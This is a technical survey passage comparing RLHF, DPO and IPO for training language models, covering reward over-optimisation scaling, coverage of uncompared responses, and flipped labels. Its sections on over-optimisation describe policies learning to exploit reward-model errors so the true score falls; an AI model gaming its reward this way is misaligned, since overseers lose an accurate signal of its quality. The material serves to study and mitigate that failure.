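Gao and colleagues tested reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to find a formula for how the true score rises and falls. Most of their experiments used no KL penalty in the second stage. They held back a tenth of their 100,000 comparisons for testing.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true score under PPO followed the curve

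gain = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data. The formula is unreliable very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. Beyond the peak it shrinks, and it falls to zero at a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large as at the peak.

A better reward model mainly lowers b, since a hardly changed with the reward model's size. According to the formula, reducing b from a/3 to a/4 moves the peak to a KL divergence 7.4 times as large and doubles the highest gain.

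Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n responses and the policy stays the same. The curve for best-of-n was d × (a − bd), with different constants, so the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. Reinforcement learning reached the same improvement at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise.

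For the true score to fall, the reward model's errors must be worse among the responses that the policy learns to produce. Random noise alone would not cause the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high scores then still raises the true score, but by less than it raises the reward model's score. If the noise and the true scores have equal variance, the true score rises half as much.

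Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model for four passes over the comparisons gave the same true score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. Zhu and colleagues' reward models got worse with extra passes, perhaps because their labels, unlike Gao and colleagues', were noisy. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size.

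Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the same curve fits the judged win rates of direct methods, so over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model.

Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 2026 with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true scores, and trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain in true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation, although the logarithm without the square root fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

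According to Aouad and colleagues' theory, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the KL divergence that a developer can safely allow by only about 2.3. They used best-of-n sampling, and also reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt to approximate RLHF's ideal policy, rather than training policies with PPO. Their results therefore describe the limits of the reward model but not any errors that PPO adds.

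### What happens when RLHF and DPO compete?

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO and PPO on dialogue and programming. It also tested iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new responses, a reward model or a set of programming tests labels them, and DPO trains the model on the labeled responses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained models with each method on the same five preference datasets and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks.

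| Task and measure | Model | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu: dialogue, score from a separate reward model | Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Xu: safety, share of safe responses | Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Xu: safety, helpfulness score | Llama 2 7B | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Xu: introductory programming (APPS) | Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
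| Xu: competition programming (CodeContests) | Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| Ivison: benchmark average over five datasets | Tülu 2 13B | 56.8 | 57.7 | not tested | 58.4 |

PPO usually did best, though iterative DPO was slightly safer. When GPT-4 compared the dialogue responses directly, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. Both studies compare the quality of finished models, so PPO's better results do not show that DPO overfit.

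Xu and colleagues partly explain PPO's lead by proving that every policy RLHF can learn also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO can learn policies RLHF cannot. In their example, the reference policy gives two responses 50% each and a third 0%, and the only comparison favours the first response over the second. DPO's loss is as low as possible whenever the second response has zero probability, so DPO may give the third response 90%. RLHF can't give the third response any probability, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

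The example depends on the reference policy giving the third response exactly zero probability. If it gave that response even a tiny probability, some reward model with the same loss would lead RLHF to the same policy. Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability, so the theorem does not show that the methods differ in practice.

Xu and colleagues' small simulation, with eight prompts and eight possible responses, is more relevant. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one group of these responses from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept their probability low because it sampled from the current policy and applied the KL penalty to those samples.

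### Reward model or fresh responses?

Iterative DPO, which used both fresh responses and a reward model, closed about 63% of the gap in reward score between DPO and PPO in the dialogue task. This helps show where PPO's advantage comes from, but the experiment can't separate the effect of fresh responses from that of the reward model. In the safety task, iterative DPO made responses much safer without making them more helpful.

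An underfitted reward model cannot explain the programming results, because PPO did not use a learned reward model. It received a reward of 10 if a program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. On APPS, iterative DPO did worse than the model it started from, even though it also had fresh programs and accurate labels based on tests.

Differences in training may explain part of the result. For iterative DPO, the model wrote only five programs per problem. When none was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, which might look quite unlike the model's own code. On CodeContests, the model trained with ordinary DPO learned only from programs in the dataset and produced meaningless code after a single pass through them. Poor coverage seems a more likely cause of that failure than repeated training.

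PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64, it solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues raised PPO's score to 44.4% by normalising its estimates of how much better each response was than expected, using larger batches and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. The last change let the policy move further from the original model, so part of PPO's success came from restraining the policy less.

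In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, PPO beat DPO by an average of only 0.7 points. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets.

Ivison and colleagues also varied the reward model and scored each version on RewardBench, which tests how well a reward model identifies the better of two responses. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 73.6, but raised the PPO policy's benchmark average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on a wider mix of data raised its score to 79.8, but the policy's average fell to 61.6. The exception was school mathematics, where the larger reward model raised the policy's accuracy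 from 53% to 58%. Overall, a more accurate reward model did little to improve the policy, so reward-model accuracy probably does not account for most of PPO's lead.

Other experiments favour DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that DPO beat PPO when both started from Alpaca-7B. The paper attributes this to the reward model overrating unfamiliar responses, which PPO then learned to produce. It adds that DPO can overfit its training data and favour unfamiliar responses too.

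Shi and colleagues similarly attribute DPO's win over PPO in one of the original DPO experiments to a weak reward model. They consider it weak because it started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three passes over the data. The number of passes is poor evidence of weakness, since Zhu and colleagues' reward models began to overfit after one or two. A small reward model could be weak because it underfits or because it overfits, and only testing it on held-out comparisons would show which.

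In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that RLHF should have the advantage in principle, because improving its objective also improves a form of win rate. They prove that this is not true of DPO. In their experiments, however, methods that optimise win rates directly did worse than expected because they were hard to train. Optimisation success predicted final quality better than the choice of objective did. They therefore recommend running methods such as RLHF with several random seeds, and choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate.

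## What happens when comparisons are scarce?

A preference dataset may have too few comparisons to show reliably which responses people prefer, or it may leave out responses that the trained policy could generate. Collecting more labels on the same pairs reduces noise but provides no information about the missing responses.

### One pair and a handful of labels

The effect of a small sample is easiest to calculate for two responses. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of them, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.39 under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose also that the reference policy gives each response a probability of 50%. The table shows the average change, relative to the reference policy, in the true score minus the KL penalty (with a weight of 1). Each method is trained until its loss reaches its minimum.

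| Labels on the pair | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.25 | RLHF, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| 3 | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.14 |
| 10 | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Unlimited | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.20 |

IPO has a smaller β here because it moves the policy less than DPO does at the same β. The RLHF column uses the previous section's penalty on large score differences, with λ = 0.1.

All three methods favor the response that most labels prefer, so they rank the pair wrongly equally often, 20% of the time with one label and 10% with three. They differ in how far they move the policy on weak evidence. With a single label, DPO puts all the probability on one response, which on average is worse than no training. With ten labels, the methods perform almost equally well. With unlimited labels, RLHF performs worst because the penalty on its reward model still holds the score difference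 at 0.90 instead of 1.39. DPO with the same penalty would match the RLHF column exactly.

The top row overstates the danger for a language model, which can pool the labels from similar prompts.

### When only a few features matter

A reward model may also need fewer comparisons than DPO because its task is simpler. In the two-token task of Shi and colleagues from the previous section, DPO's squared error is of order d/n, while that of a reward model restricted to the k features that matter is of order (k log d)/n.

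The reward model has the advantage because it takes the finished response as input. The second token's score includes a term that depends on all d features of the first token, but for the reward model this term is already part of a single input feature. A policy has to account for the term when choosing the first token.

With 1,000 features, of which 50 matter, the formulas give these squared errors, leaving out constants:

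| Comparisons | DPO | Reward model, best set of 50 features | Reward model, faster standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.019 |

All these figures are upper bounds on the error. The matching lower bound for DPO holds only with at least about d² comparisons, which is a million here. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that DPO is at a disadvantage in the top two rows, where comparisons are scarce.

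The proven gap in the quality of the final policy is narrower still. In this example, RLHF's policy is provably better than DPO's only between about 1 million and 2.9 million comparisons. Beyond that range, RLHF's worst case is worse than DPO's best case, so the bounds no longer show which method is better.

The construction is also very specific, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that scores are linear in the features, and that the second token repeats the first in every compared response. Both methods start with the correct weights for the second token. The error covers only the pairs in the dataset, not how well either method handles new responses. If a linear model instead chooses a whole response in one step, Shi and colleagues find no difference in how many comparisons the two methods need.

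The assumption that few features matter is more plausible. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model can use only 4.2% to 7.5% of a pretrained network's features. In their own experiment, a reward model learned more than DPO from small samples, but they did not test IPO, so we can't use the result to rank all three methods.

### Margin and connectivity

A model can learn much more from one dataset than from another of the same size. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this difference to two properties they call margin and connectivity.

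The margin is the difference between two responses' true scores. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating that difference is smaller than the margin. An error of 0.5 can reverse the ranking of a pair with a margin of 0.2, but not one with a margin of 1.39.

Connectivity measures how well the comparisons tie the responses together. It is defined using a ratio for each pair of candidate sets of scores. The numerator is the mean squared disagreement between their predicted score differences on the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of the difference between their scores across the responses that matter in testing. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. If it is low, two very different sets of scores can look almost identical on the data. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

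The table gives the connectivity for four responses, each with its own score, assuming each listed pair is equally common in the data and each response is equally common in testing.

| Pairs that labellers compare | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| All six pairs | 2.67 |
| A with each of B, C and D | 1.33 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D | 0.78 |
| A–B and C–D only | 0 |

The error bound is 3.4 times as large for the chain from A to D as for all six pairs, because errors accumulate along the chain. In the last row, where the only compared pairs are A-B and C-D, adding 10 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change the prediction for either pair. More labels on those pairs would therefore not show whether A is better than C.

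Language-model data usually looks like the last row, since each response tends to appear in only one comparison. Responses from different comparisons are then connected only through features that the network shares between them. This also applies to DPO and IPO, because their losses too depend only on differences within compared pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their theory on 16 artificial items with a small neural network. Spacing the true scores evenly, which widens the smallest margins, made the learned rankings more accurate, mainly when comparisons were few. Connectivity and accuracy both fell when the rejected responses were chosen to be nearly all very bad or nearly all very good, although high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

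They also separated the effect of scarce data from the effect of a wrong preference model. When the Bradley-Terry model was true, the average error in predicted preferences fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When it was false, the error fell from 10.2 points to 6.6. The false assumption added between 3.1 and 4.3 points at every reported sample size, and more data did not remove this error. With 128 comparisons, scarcity added more error than the wrong model did.

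An experiment on real data used simple reward models with fixed features from Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. All the models were tested on UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
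| SHP (posts from Reddit) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP's high connectivity could explain why accuracy is higher on it than on the two datasets with larger margins. But accuracy is no worse on PKU-SafeRLHF than on Anthropic's data, even though PKU-SafeRLHF has both a smaller margin and lower connectivity. The four datasets also differ in subject matter and label quality, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for the theory.

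### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains two contradictory judgements, one that a is better than b and one that b is better than a, and no comparisons involving c.

| Policy (a, b, c) | Average DPO loss, β = 1 | Average IPO loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
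| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.84 | 1.46 |

Any policy that gives a and b equal probability minimises both losses. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who use this example for DPO, count the policy that puts all its probability on c among these minimisers. Strictly, that policy is a limit, because the log-ratio gap between a and b is undefined when both probabilities are zero. Changing β does not help, because the gap is zero in each of the first three rows.

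The contradiction is needed only to give DPO a finite minimum. With IPO, a single judgement leaves the same freedom, as an earlier example showed. Multiplying the probabilities of all the compared responses by the same factor leaves every gap unchanged, and the remaining probability can go to any uncompared response.

Azar and colleagues report that on the contradictory dataset, IPO stays near the reference policy while DPO rules c out. Their curves probably come from different data than the dataset they print, because neither loss pushes c up or down on these two judgements. If c does stay near its reference probability, that is because training starts there. Under either method, a run that started with c at 98% and the rest split equally would leave c at 98%.

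The theorem that IPO has a unique solution does not cover this case, because it requires a sampling distribution that includes every response the reference policy can produce. In the proof, the loss contains a squared term for each pair of responses, weighted by how often the sampling distribution produces both. If it never produces a response c, all the terms that involve c vanish, and the loss no longer depends on how much probability the policy gives c. A language model gives some probability to practically every sequence of tokens, and a finite dataset contains almost none of them. A real dataset therefore always leaves the probabilities of some responses undetermined, and the theorem applies only to unlimited data.

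The two judgements don't determine c's score in RLHF's reward model either. But once the reward model is trained, its scores determine a single best policy for the second stage, and β limits how far that policy moves from the reference. If the reward model gives all three responses the same score, the policy stays at the reference. If it wrongly scores c three points higher than the others, the policy gives c a probability of 91% with β = 1 and 40% with β = 10. So RLHF can also favour a response that was never compared, but a larger β weakens this effect.

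### Where the probability goes

In a language model, training on a and b usually changes the probability of c too, because all responses share the same parameters. Rafailov and colleagues studied where the probability goes using a small artificial task in which a policy makes three choices in a row, with three options each time, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network on three example sequences. They then trained it on a single preference pair made from two of those sequences, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

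All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the training data, often concentrating it on a few. The chosen sequence could lose probability along with the rejected one. IPO's finite target did not prevent this, because it fixes only the gap between the two. Results varied a lot between runs, and in some, DPO kept much of its probability on the chosen sequence. The experiment shows that probability can move outside the training data under both losses, but one preference pair is too extreme a case to show how much to expect in practice. The experiment also did not include RLHF.

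Moving probability to responses that were never compared is sometimes right. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose features lie on a straight line, the second halfway between the others. If labellers compare only the first two, whose scores are 1 and 5.5, a linear model gives the third a score of 10. (The printed example has the scores in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.) With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the best policy gives the third response 99% probability, and both compared responses become less likely. A reward model with the same features would give the third response the same score, so RLHF would also favour it, as DPO does, and both methods would do so even if that response were terrible.

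Song and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. Labellers compared only the first 50 responses. DPO and RLHF both correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50.

Without the shared features, DPO trained on 500 unrelated responses, half of them uncompared, raised the probability of the uncompared half regardless of quality. The DPO loss alone doesn't determine whether uncompared responses gain or lose probability, so this result must depend on some detail of the training set-up. With one adjustable number per response, a uniform start and plain gradient descent, each step raises one compared response's number and lowers another's by the same amount, so the uncompared responses can only lose probability or stay where they are.

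### Why RLHF can manage with less coverage

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO can fail badly when the data doesn't cover all responses, and that RLHF needs less coverage. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the compared responses come from the reference policy.

The strong condition, global coverage, requires that no policy make any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Since a policy could put all its probability on one response, C must be at least 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, C must be at least about 10³⁰.

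The proof for DPO uses three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference policy. Suppose DPO underestimates the scores of the first two by only 0.1. Each one's probability is then its ideal value multiplied by exp(−0.1/β). With β = 0.1, the first two together get 37% of the probability and the third gets 63%. With β = 1, the third gets about 10%. Any positive probability on the third response makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite, so RLHF's objective is negative infinity in both cases.

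For IPO, Song and colleagues allow unlimited comparisons of the first two responses. The loss fixes only the ratio between those two responses' probabilities, so the policy can give the third response any share of the remaining probability. They give the wrong value for this ratio in their proof, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

The penalty is infinite only when the reference probability is exactly zero, but a tiny probability leads to much the same failure. Suppose the reference policy generates the third response one time in a million and the other two equally often. The DPO policy that gives the third response a 63% probability then has a KL divergence of about 8 from the reference policy. The average squared error in the scores barely changes, because the third response almost never appears in the data.

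RLHF avoids this failure if the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits, say from −R to R. The proof has two steps:

- RLHF's best policy is the tilted policy for the learned scores. Its KL divergence equals its average score divided by β, minus log Z. Since log Z is at least the reference policy's average score divided by β, the KL divergence is at most 2R/β.
- The data therefore only has to cover policies within that distance of the reference. A policy that puts most of its probability on a response the reference never writes lies infinitely far away, so it cannot be the result.

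RLHF can enforce this limit because it calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, whereas DPO and IPO use only the recorded pairs.

Developers often clip or rescale rewards, so limits on the scores are realistic. Without such limits, RLHF could fail in the same way, by giving the third response an unlimited score. The guarantee can also be very loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of 20, and RLHF could make a response up to 485 million times more likely than the reference policy does.

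### Fresh responses without new labels

If the problem is where the penalty applies, adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO should help. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) does this. The policy generates new responses during training, but they are used only to estimate the KL divergence, without labels or a reward model.

They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

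| Model | Method | Judged win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did when training continued for five passes through the data. This is good evidence that part of DPO's drift comes from never sampling responses from the model being trained. HyPO's win rates were still below those reported for PPO, so using fresh samples to compute the penalty does not explain all of PPO's lead.

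With Llama 3 8B, HyPO beat DPO by 2.3 percentage points on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2. HyPO also penalized long responses in that experiment, so the gain may not come from the KL term. Sampling slowed HyPO's training, and one pass took 18 hours compared with 3 for DPO.

### Fresh responses with new labels

Developers can go further and have the new responses labelled. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why this can save so many comparisons. They study iterative DPO, which trains in rounds on newly labelled responses from the current policy, and they keep the original reference policy in every round.

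At first, good responses are rare in the samples, so each comparison gives little information about them. After one round, the policy produces them more often, so the next batch is more informative. Kim and colleagues prove that coverage keeps improving in this way if each batch is large enough.

Let C now stand for how poorly the worst policy within the allowed distance covers the ideal one, R for that distance, and ε for the acceptable error in the policy's parameters. In the worst case, any method that samples only from the reference policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. DPO in rounds needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε). If C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and we ignore constants, sampling only from the reference policy takes 1,000,000 comparisons and DPO in rounds takes about 39,000.

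Even with fresh sampling, each batch must contain at least about C comparisons. The theory also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the policy can represent the ideal solution, and that the labeller's choices follow people's true preferences. If the labeller is an AI judge whose preferences differ from people's, the policy learns the judge's preferences instead.

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the dependence on C. They draw half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to make the comparisons as informative as possible, and two rounds are then enough. However, calculating that distribution requires solving a separate problem for every prompt, which would be hard to do with a language model. In their language model experiments, DPO with fresh responses did better than DPO on a fixed dataset and improved steadily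 from round to round.

The choice of reference policy matters when training runs in rounds. Some methods replace the reference with the latest policy each round, so the changes compound. Suppose two responses start at 50% each, their scores differ by 1, and β = 1. The probability of the better one reaches 73% after one round, 95% after three and more than 99.99% after ten. Repeated updates therefore have the same result as unbounded fitting, even though each round has a finite target. Kim and colleagues recommend either keeping the original reference or subtracting from the reward what the policy has already learned.

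Their analysis covers DPO, not IPO, for which fresh sampling also changes the goal, as an earlier section explained.

Fresh responses also cannot help with preferences that the policy cannot express. Shi and colleagues give an example with two good responses, each with a score of 12, and a bad one with a score of 0. The policy can make one good response more likely only by making the other less likely, and the bad one's probability always falls between theirs. DPO's best fit leaves all three at one third, even with fresh, labelled responses. RLHF gives one good response a probability of 87%, the bad one 12% and the other good one 2%, which raises the average score from 8 to 10.6.

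## Which method copes best with wrong labels?

Labellers sometimes misread a response or click the wrong button, so the dataset records the opposite of what they think. Let ε be the share of labels flipped in this way. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than a quarter of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data is noisy. These estimates probably include some honest disagreement, since a single label cannot show whether the labeller made a mistake or held a minority view.

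In theory, IPO limits the damage from one flipped label better than DPO does. This advantage matters less when many similar pairs share the same parameters, and it doesn't help much if the labeling errors are all biased in the same direction.

### What random flips do to the targets

Suppose labels flip at random and a share p of people prefers one response. The share of recorded labels that favour it is then

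q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2). With repeated labels, the left-hand side is IPO's target for βh. Random flips therefore multiply that target by 1 − 2ε, and its sign stays correct as long as ε is below 50%. DPO's target for βh is the log-odds of q.

| Flip rate | IPO, 80% preference | DPO, 80% preference | IPO, 100% preference | DPO, 100% preference |
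|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 1.39 | 0.50 | infinite |
| 10% | 0.24 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The entries are targets for βh, so dividing by β gives the target for h. In the last column, flipped labels stop DPO from fitting without bound, because the better response now loses some of its recorded comparisons.

For IPO, randomly flipping labels has the same effect as increasing β. With unlimited data and independent sampling, training at β = 0.1 with 10% of labels flipped gives the same policy as training at β = 0.125 with correct labels. A developer who knows the flip rate ε can undo the effect by multiplying β by 1 − 2ε.

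DPO has no equally simple correction, because random flips can turn preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model into recorded labels that don't. Suppose labellers prefer A to B and B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 94% of the time, as the model requires. With 10% of labels flipped, the recorded shares are 74%, 74% and 85%. Under the model, the first two shares now imply 89% for A over C, rather than the recorded 85%.

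### One wrong label on one pair

If a pair's only label is wrong, DPO moves the policy towards the worse response without limit, while IPO stops at a gap of 1/(2β). IPO's error can still be large when β is small. If the reference policy gives two responses 50% each, IPO's best policy produces the worse one 62% of the time with β = 1, but more than 99% of the time with β = 0.1.

During training, however, IPO can pull the model towards a wrong label more strongly than DPO does. Training on other pairs may already have led the model to favour the better response, so the gap on a mislabelled pair can be well below zero. The table shows how strongly each loss then pulls towards the recorded choice, measured by the size of its slope with respect to βh, with IPO's loss written as (βh − 1/2)².

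| βh on the mislabelled pair | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| −2 | 5.0 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 11.0 | 0.99 |

The weight DPO's gradient gives a pair never exceeds 1, while IPO's grows in proportion to the pair's distance from its target, as the gradient formula in *3D-Properties* (2024) also shows. A few badly misranked pairs can therefore dominate an IPO training step.

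The cases in the bottom rows should be uncommon under IPO, because correctly labelled pairs stop increasing h once βh reaches 0.5. They could still occur on pairs with unusually strong features. Clipping large gradients, a common precaution, would limit the harm.

### How flips reach an RLHF policy

In RLHF, a wrong label directly affects only the reward model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the reward model then fits q, the preference share after flips, instead of the true share p. With 10% flips, an 80% preference gives a score difference of 1.05 instead of 1.39. Ideal DPO has the same error, because the proof that it agrees with ideal RLHF holds for any preferences, including those distorted by flips.

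The second stage of RLHF uses no labels, but the policy can still learn to exploit errors that flipped labels caused in the reward model, including on prompts that no labeller saw.

Sharing parameters across similar prompts averages out some of the noise from wrong labels, as it does with honest disagreement. In the earlier example of 100 similar prompts with an 80% preference, flipping 10% of the labels changes the split from about 80–20 to 74–26. A reward model or policy that fits the whole group therefore still learns a preference in the right direction.

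Im and Li analyse when this averaging works for DPO, IPO and similar losses early in training. They assume that the model's internal features form two clusters, one for prompts where the first answer is right and one for prompts where the second is. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate on new pairs stays near zero until ε gets close to 50%. When the clusters are less separated, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. By that formula, flipping 30% of labels requires about six times as many comparisons as having all labels correct, and flipping 40% requires 25 times as many.

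Their theory doesn't cover RLHF's second stage, but the averaging argument should also apply to a reward model, which learns from the same pairs.

### Experiments with random flips

No study appears to have trained RLHF, DPO and IPO on the same flipped labels, so RLHF's ranking here rests on the argument about its reward model.

The clearest comparison of DPO and IPO is in *ROPO* (2024), which flipped 20% of the labels at random in datasets of summaries and instructions. The judged win rate fell by up to 14.4 percentage points for DPO and 5.0 for IPO. For DPO, a second or third pass through the noisy data generally gave worse results than the first. The theory predicts both findings when models fit individual wrong labels.

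Im and Li found much less difference between the losses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, IPO and SLiC for two passes with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped, averaging ten runs at each rate. The data came from Anthropic's tests of whether a model endorses statements such as a wish to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on held-out pairs followed similar curves for all three losses, and depended more on how well the model separated the two kinds of statement. It stayed high up to higher flip rates on a topic where the average features of the two kinds were 18.3 apart than on one where they were 5.1 apart.

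The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Accuracy depends only on which response the model favours, and random flips tend to weaken preferences without reversing them. A judged win rate also depends on how far the policy has moved.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) show how far apart these two measures can be. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, using β = 0.01 and three random seeds. They then used a reward model to compare the trained model's responses on 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO for two epochs (passes through the data) on the original labels.

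| DPO training | 0% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate after one epoch | 37.8% | 33.6% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| Win rate after two epochs | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Accuracy on clean test pairs after two epochs | 66.7% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

When 30% of the labels were flipped, the win rate of the model's responses after two epochs was 15.5 points lower than with no added flips, but its accuracy at ranking pairs was only 1.4 points lower.

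The second epoch helped at every flip rate, unlike in *ROPO*, though its benefit fell from 12.2 points without flips to 8.1 points with 30% of labels flipped. Luo and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters at a low learning rate, which may have left the model little opportunity to memorise wrong labels. The damage from flipped labels looks more like undertraining than overfitting. At the start of training, each flipped label cancels a correct one on average, so flipping 30% of labels leaves only 40% of the original training signal.

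### Corrected versions of DPO

Two well-known corrections use an estimate of the flip rate but work in opposite directions. Conservative DPO, the label-smoothing method described earlier, has a finite target even on a single label.

Robust DPO, or rDPO, comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). If ℓ(h) is the DPO loss for the recorded choice and ℓ(−h) the loss for its reverse, the rDPO loss is

((1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h)) / (1 − 2ε)

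Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on correct labels. It subtracts the effect that the flips are expected to have had.

Suppose people prefer one response 80% of the time, 30% of labels are flipped, and the model pools many labels. rDPO recovers the correct target for βh, which is 1.39. The target is 0.49 with DPO and 0.19 with conservative DPO. Conservative DPO's target is lower because smoothing weakens a preference that the flips have already weakened.

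On a single label, however, rDPO has no finite target, and its loss falls without limit as h grows. The same happens with pooled labels if the share that agree exceeds 1 − ε. For example, if ε is 10% and 95% of the recorded labels agree, the corrected share is 106%, which no finite gap can match.

This explains why the better correction depends on whether the model pools labels or memorises them. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, with 30% of labels flipped, the win rate after two epochs was 40.0% for rDPO, 34.5% for DPO and 29.9% for conservative DPO, the same order as their pooled targets. After one epoch, the three methods were within 1.4 points of each other at every flip rate.

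Other methods try to identify which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues' own method lowers the weight of pairs whose labels strongly contradict the current model. Its win rate was between 53% and 56% at all three flip rates, higher than DPO's with no added flips. It reached 52.8% when no labels had been flipped, so not all of the gain comes from undoing the artificial flips. At the 30% flip rate, at most about half of the pairs it flagged were really mislabelled.

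Having only one label to work from limits any such method. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped, and people prefer one response 80% of the time, even a method that knows the true preference will guess wrong 20% of the time.

### Errors that lean the same way

Averaging does not remove systematic errors. Suppose 80% of people prefer a short response to a long one, but 40% of the recorded labels come from labellers who always pick the longer one. The short response then wins only 0.6 × 80%, or 48%, of the recorded comparisons. IPO, DPO and RLHF would all learn to favour the long response slightly, and more labels of the same kind would make the mistake more certain. If 40% of the labels were instead flipped at random, the short response would still win 56% of the comparisons.

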